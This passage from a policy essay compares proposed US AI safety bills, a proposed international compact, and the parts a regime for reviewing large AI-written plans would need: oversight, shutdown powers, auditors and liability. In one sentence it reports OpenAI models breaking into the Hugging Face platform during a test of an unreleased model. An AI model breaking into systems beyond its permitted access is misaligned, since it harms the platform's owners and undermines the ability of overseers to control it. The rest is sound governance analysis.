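The American government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's order of June 2026 lets developers give the government early access to powerful models but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Several members of Congress want binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

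The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would license independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The word "imminent" would be a problem in reviewing a world plan, because in year 12 the irreversible step might be a week away and the harm 70 years away. Congress could fix this by letting the secretary suspend a step when people are about to lose control over a harm that is still decades away.

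Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That approval would not cover the plans the model writes after its release. The bill's approval procedures would still be useful if Congress added a second approval, for carrying out very large plans.

The SAFE AI Act would be the easiest to extend to cover AI-written plans. Its sponsors published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a federal minimum that states could exceed. According to Hashim and his co-authors, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were used, even internally, so the evaluators might come across an unpublished plan. The regulator could also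 require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Lawmakers intend this for automated AI research, but the same words could require people to decide before any irreversible step in an AI's plan.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems, and would require companies to keep the technical ability to comply, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Shutting down an AI wouldn't stop engineers who were already building what it had planned, so a similar law for AI-written plans would also need to cover construction.

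None of this will happen soon. Most of SAFE's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Eleven other AI bills passed a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored FRONTIER, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The Manchester Compact

A national law couldn't approve a plan for the whole solar system on everybody's behalf. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents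 quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

The first aim could cover plans with little change, since people can't step in after the last reversible stage. An agreement could define stepping in to include the power to halt work that an AI has planned, whoever is doing it. But the compact is still only a proposal, and G20 declarations aren't normally legally binding. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it in November 2027, although The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he said the world couldn't wait that long to act. The country with the most powerful models may not sign. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes President Trump's view that the only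 guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### What a review of plans would need

A law on world plans could take most of its parts from these regimes. It would first need a trigger for review, so that officials didn't have to examine routine plans such as timetables. SB 53 uses numerical thresholds, which are easy to apply but don't measure how dangerous a plan is, since a small model could write a dangerous one. The London Protocol's test of widespread, long-lasting or severe effects fits better. A plan could also qualify if it contained a large irreversible step or created new kinds of mind.

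Any threshold gives people a reason to split a project. If review began at $1 billion, a company could order 1,000 collectors at $900 million each and never trigger it, despite spending $900 billion. Ireland once exempted peat extraction on sites smaller than 50 hectares from environmental assessment. In 1999 the European Court of Justice found that the country had not assessed a single peat project, although the industry had grown considerably. The court held that governments must take account of cumulative effects. Reviewers of plans would likewise have to add up steps that serve the same end, or that make sense only if the others go ahead. Somebody would also have to look for plans that no one had written down, perhaps by reviewing each year what large groups of AI agents had done.

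The second part is disclosure. SB 53 already requires developers to report on internal use of their models. Auditors of a plan would need similar access to its full text, the rejected alternatives and a list of irreversible steps. California lets companies redact trade secrets and keeps their incident reports out of public records. There is some reason for this, since a published account of a weakness could help attackers. But a disclosure duty that is too narrow leaves out some systems and incidents entirely. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The breach that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

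Disclosure also depends on the builders knowing what they are building. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions. An American foundation had put them aboard without telling the people who ran the mission.

Illinois provides the model for independent auditors, and California's new register of AI auditors will set standards for their independence, but there may not be enough auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits only from 2030, because the California Assembly wanted to give the young industry time to grow. The final law left the audits out. The White House has now told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Government reviewers are also short of money. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute has about $10 million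 a year, or 25 cents for each page of the settlement plan if it spent its whole budget on reviewing it.

Auditors and regulators can also end up serving the companies they check, a failure known as capture. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Some of those changes may have improved the law. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October is a clearer warning. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has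 a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the safety concerns are genuine, but he also sees companies under pressure from cheaper competitors.

Experts are scarce, so the same people move between building AI and checking it. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives SB 53 reports. This is normal in a small field and doesn't show that anyone is biased. For a world plan, it would be safer if builders paid into a public fund and a government or international body chose the auditors.

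Stopping points could come from the biological policy, which requires review before work begins, and from staged approval. It is harder to decide what should happen when reviewers run late. Under the American AI Security Act, another bill before Congress, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei has suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Those periods may suit models, but even 1,000 reviewers would need about 133 days to read the settlement plan, so under a rule like the Act's it would pass by default before they had finished.

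Making every step wait for a decision has drawbacks too. American environmental impact statements took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and a wind farm does nothing for the climate while it waits for one. A reasonable rule would let reversible steps go ahead if the reviewers missed their deadline, and hold irreversible ones until people had decided. California may soon be able to enforce such a pause. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommend giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

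Liability would give builders a reason to be careful about problems that reviewers miss. SB 53's fines would give them little reason, since they are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York had planned fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations but cut the limit to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That would cover a runaway AI, but carrying out a plan exactly as written isn't an unintended action.

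Space law is stricter, because a 1972 treaty requires a state that launches an object to pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. A similar rule for world plans could make the builders pay for any serious harm they left out of the preview, which would also encourage them to disclose more.

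Most companies don't last 200 years, so the builders would need to set aside money for compensation at the start, as mining companies often do for cleaning up a site. The fund could compensate farmers in Malawi for lost sunlight, but it couldn't help an unhappy digital mind until a court agreed to hear the case.
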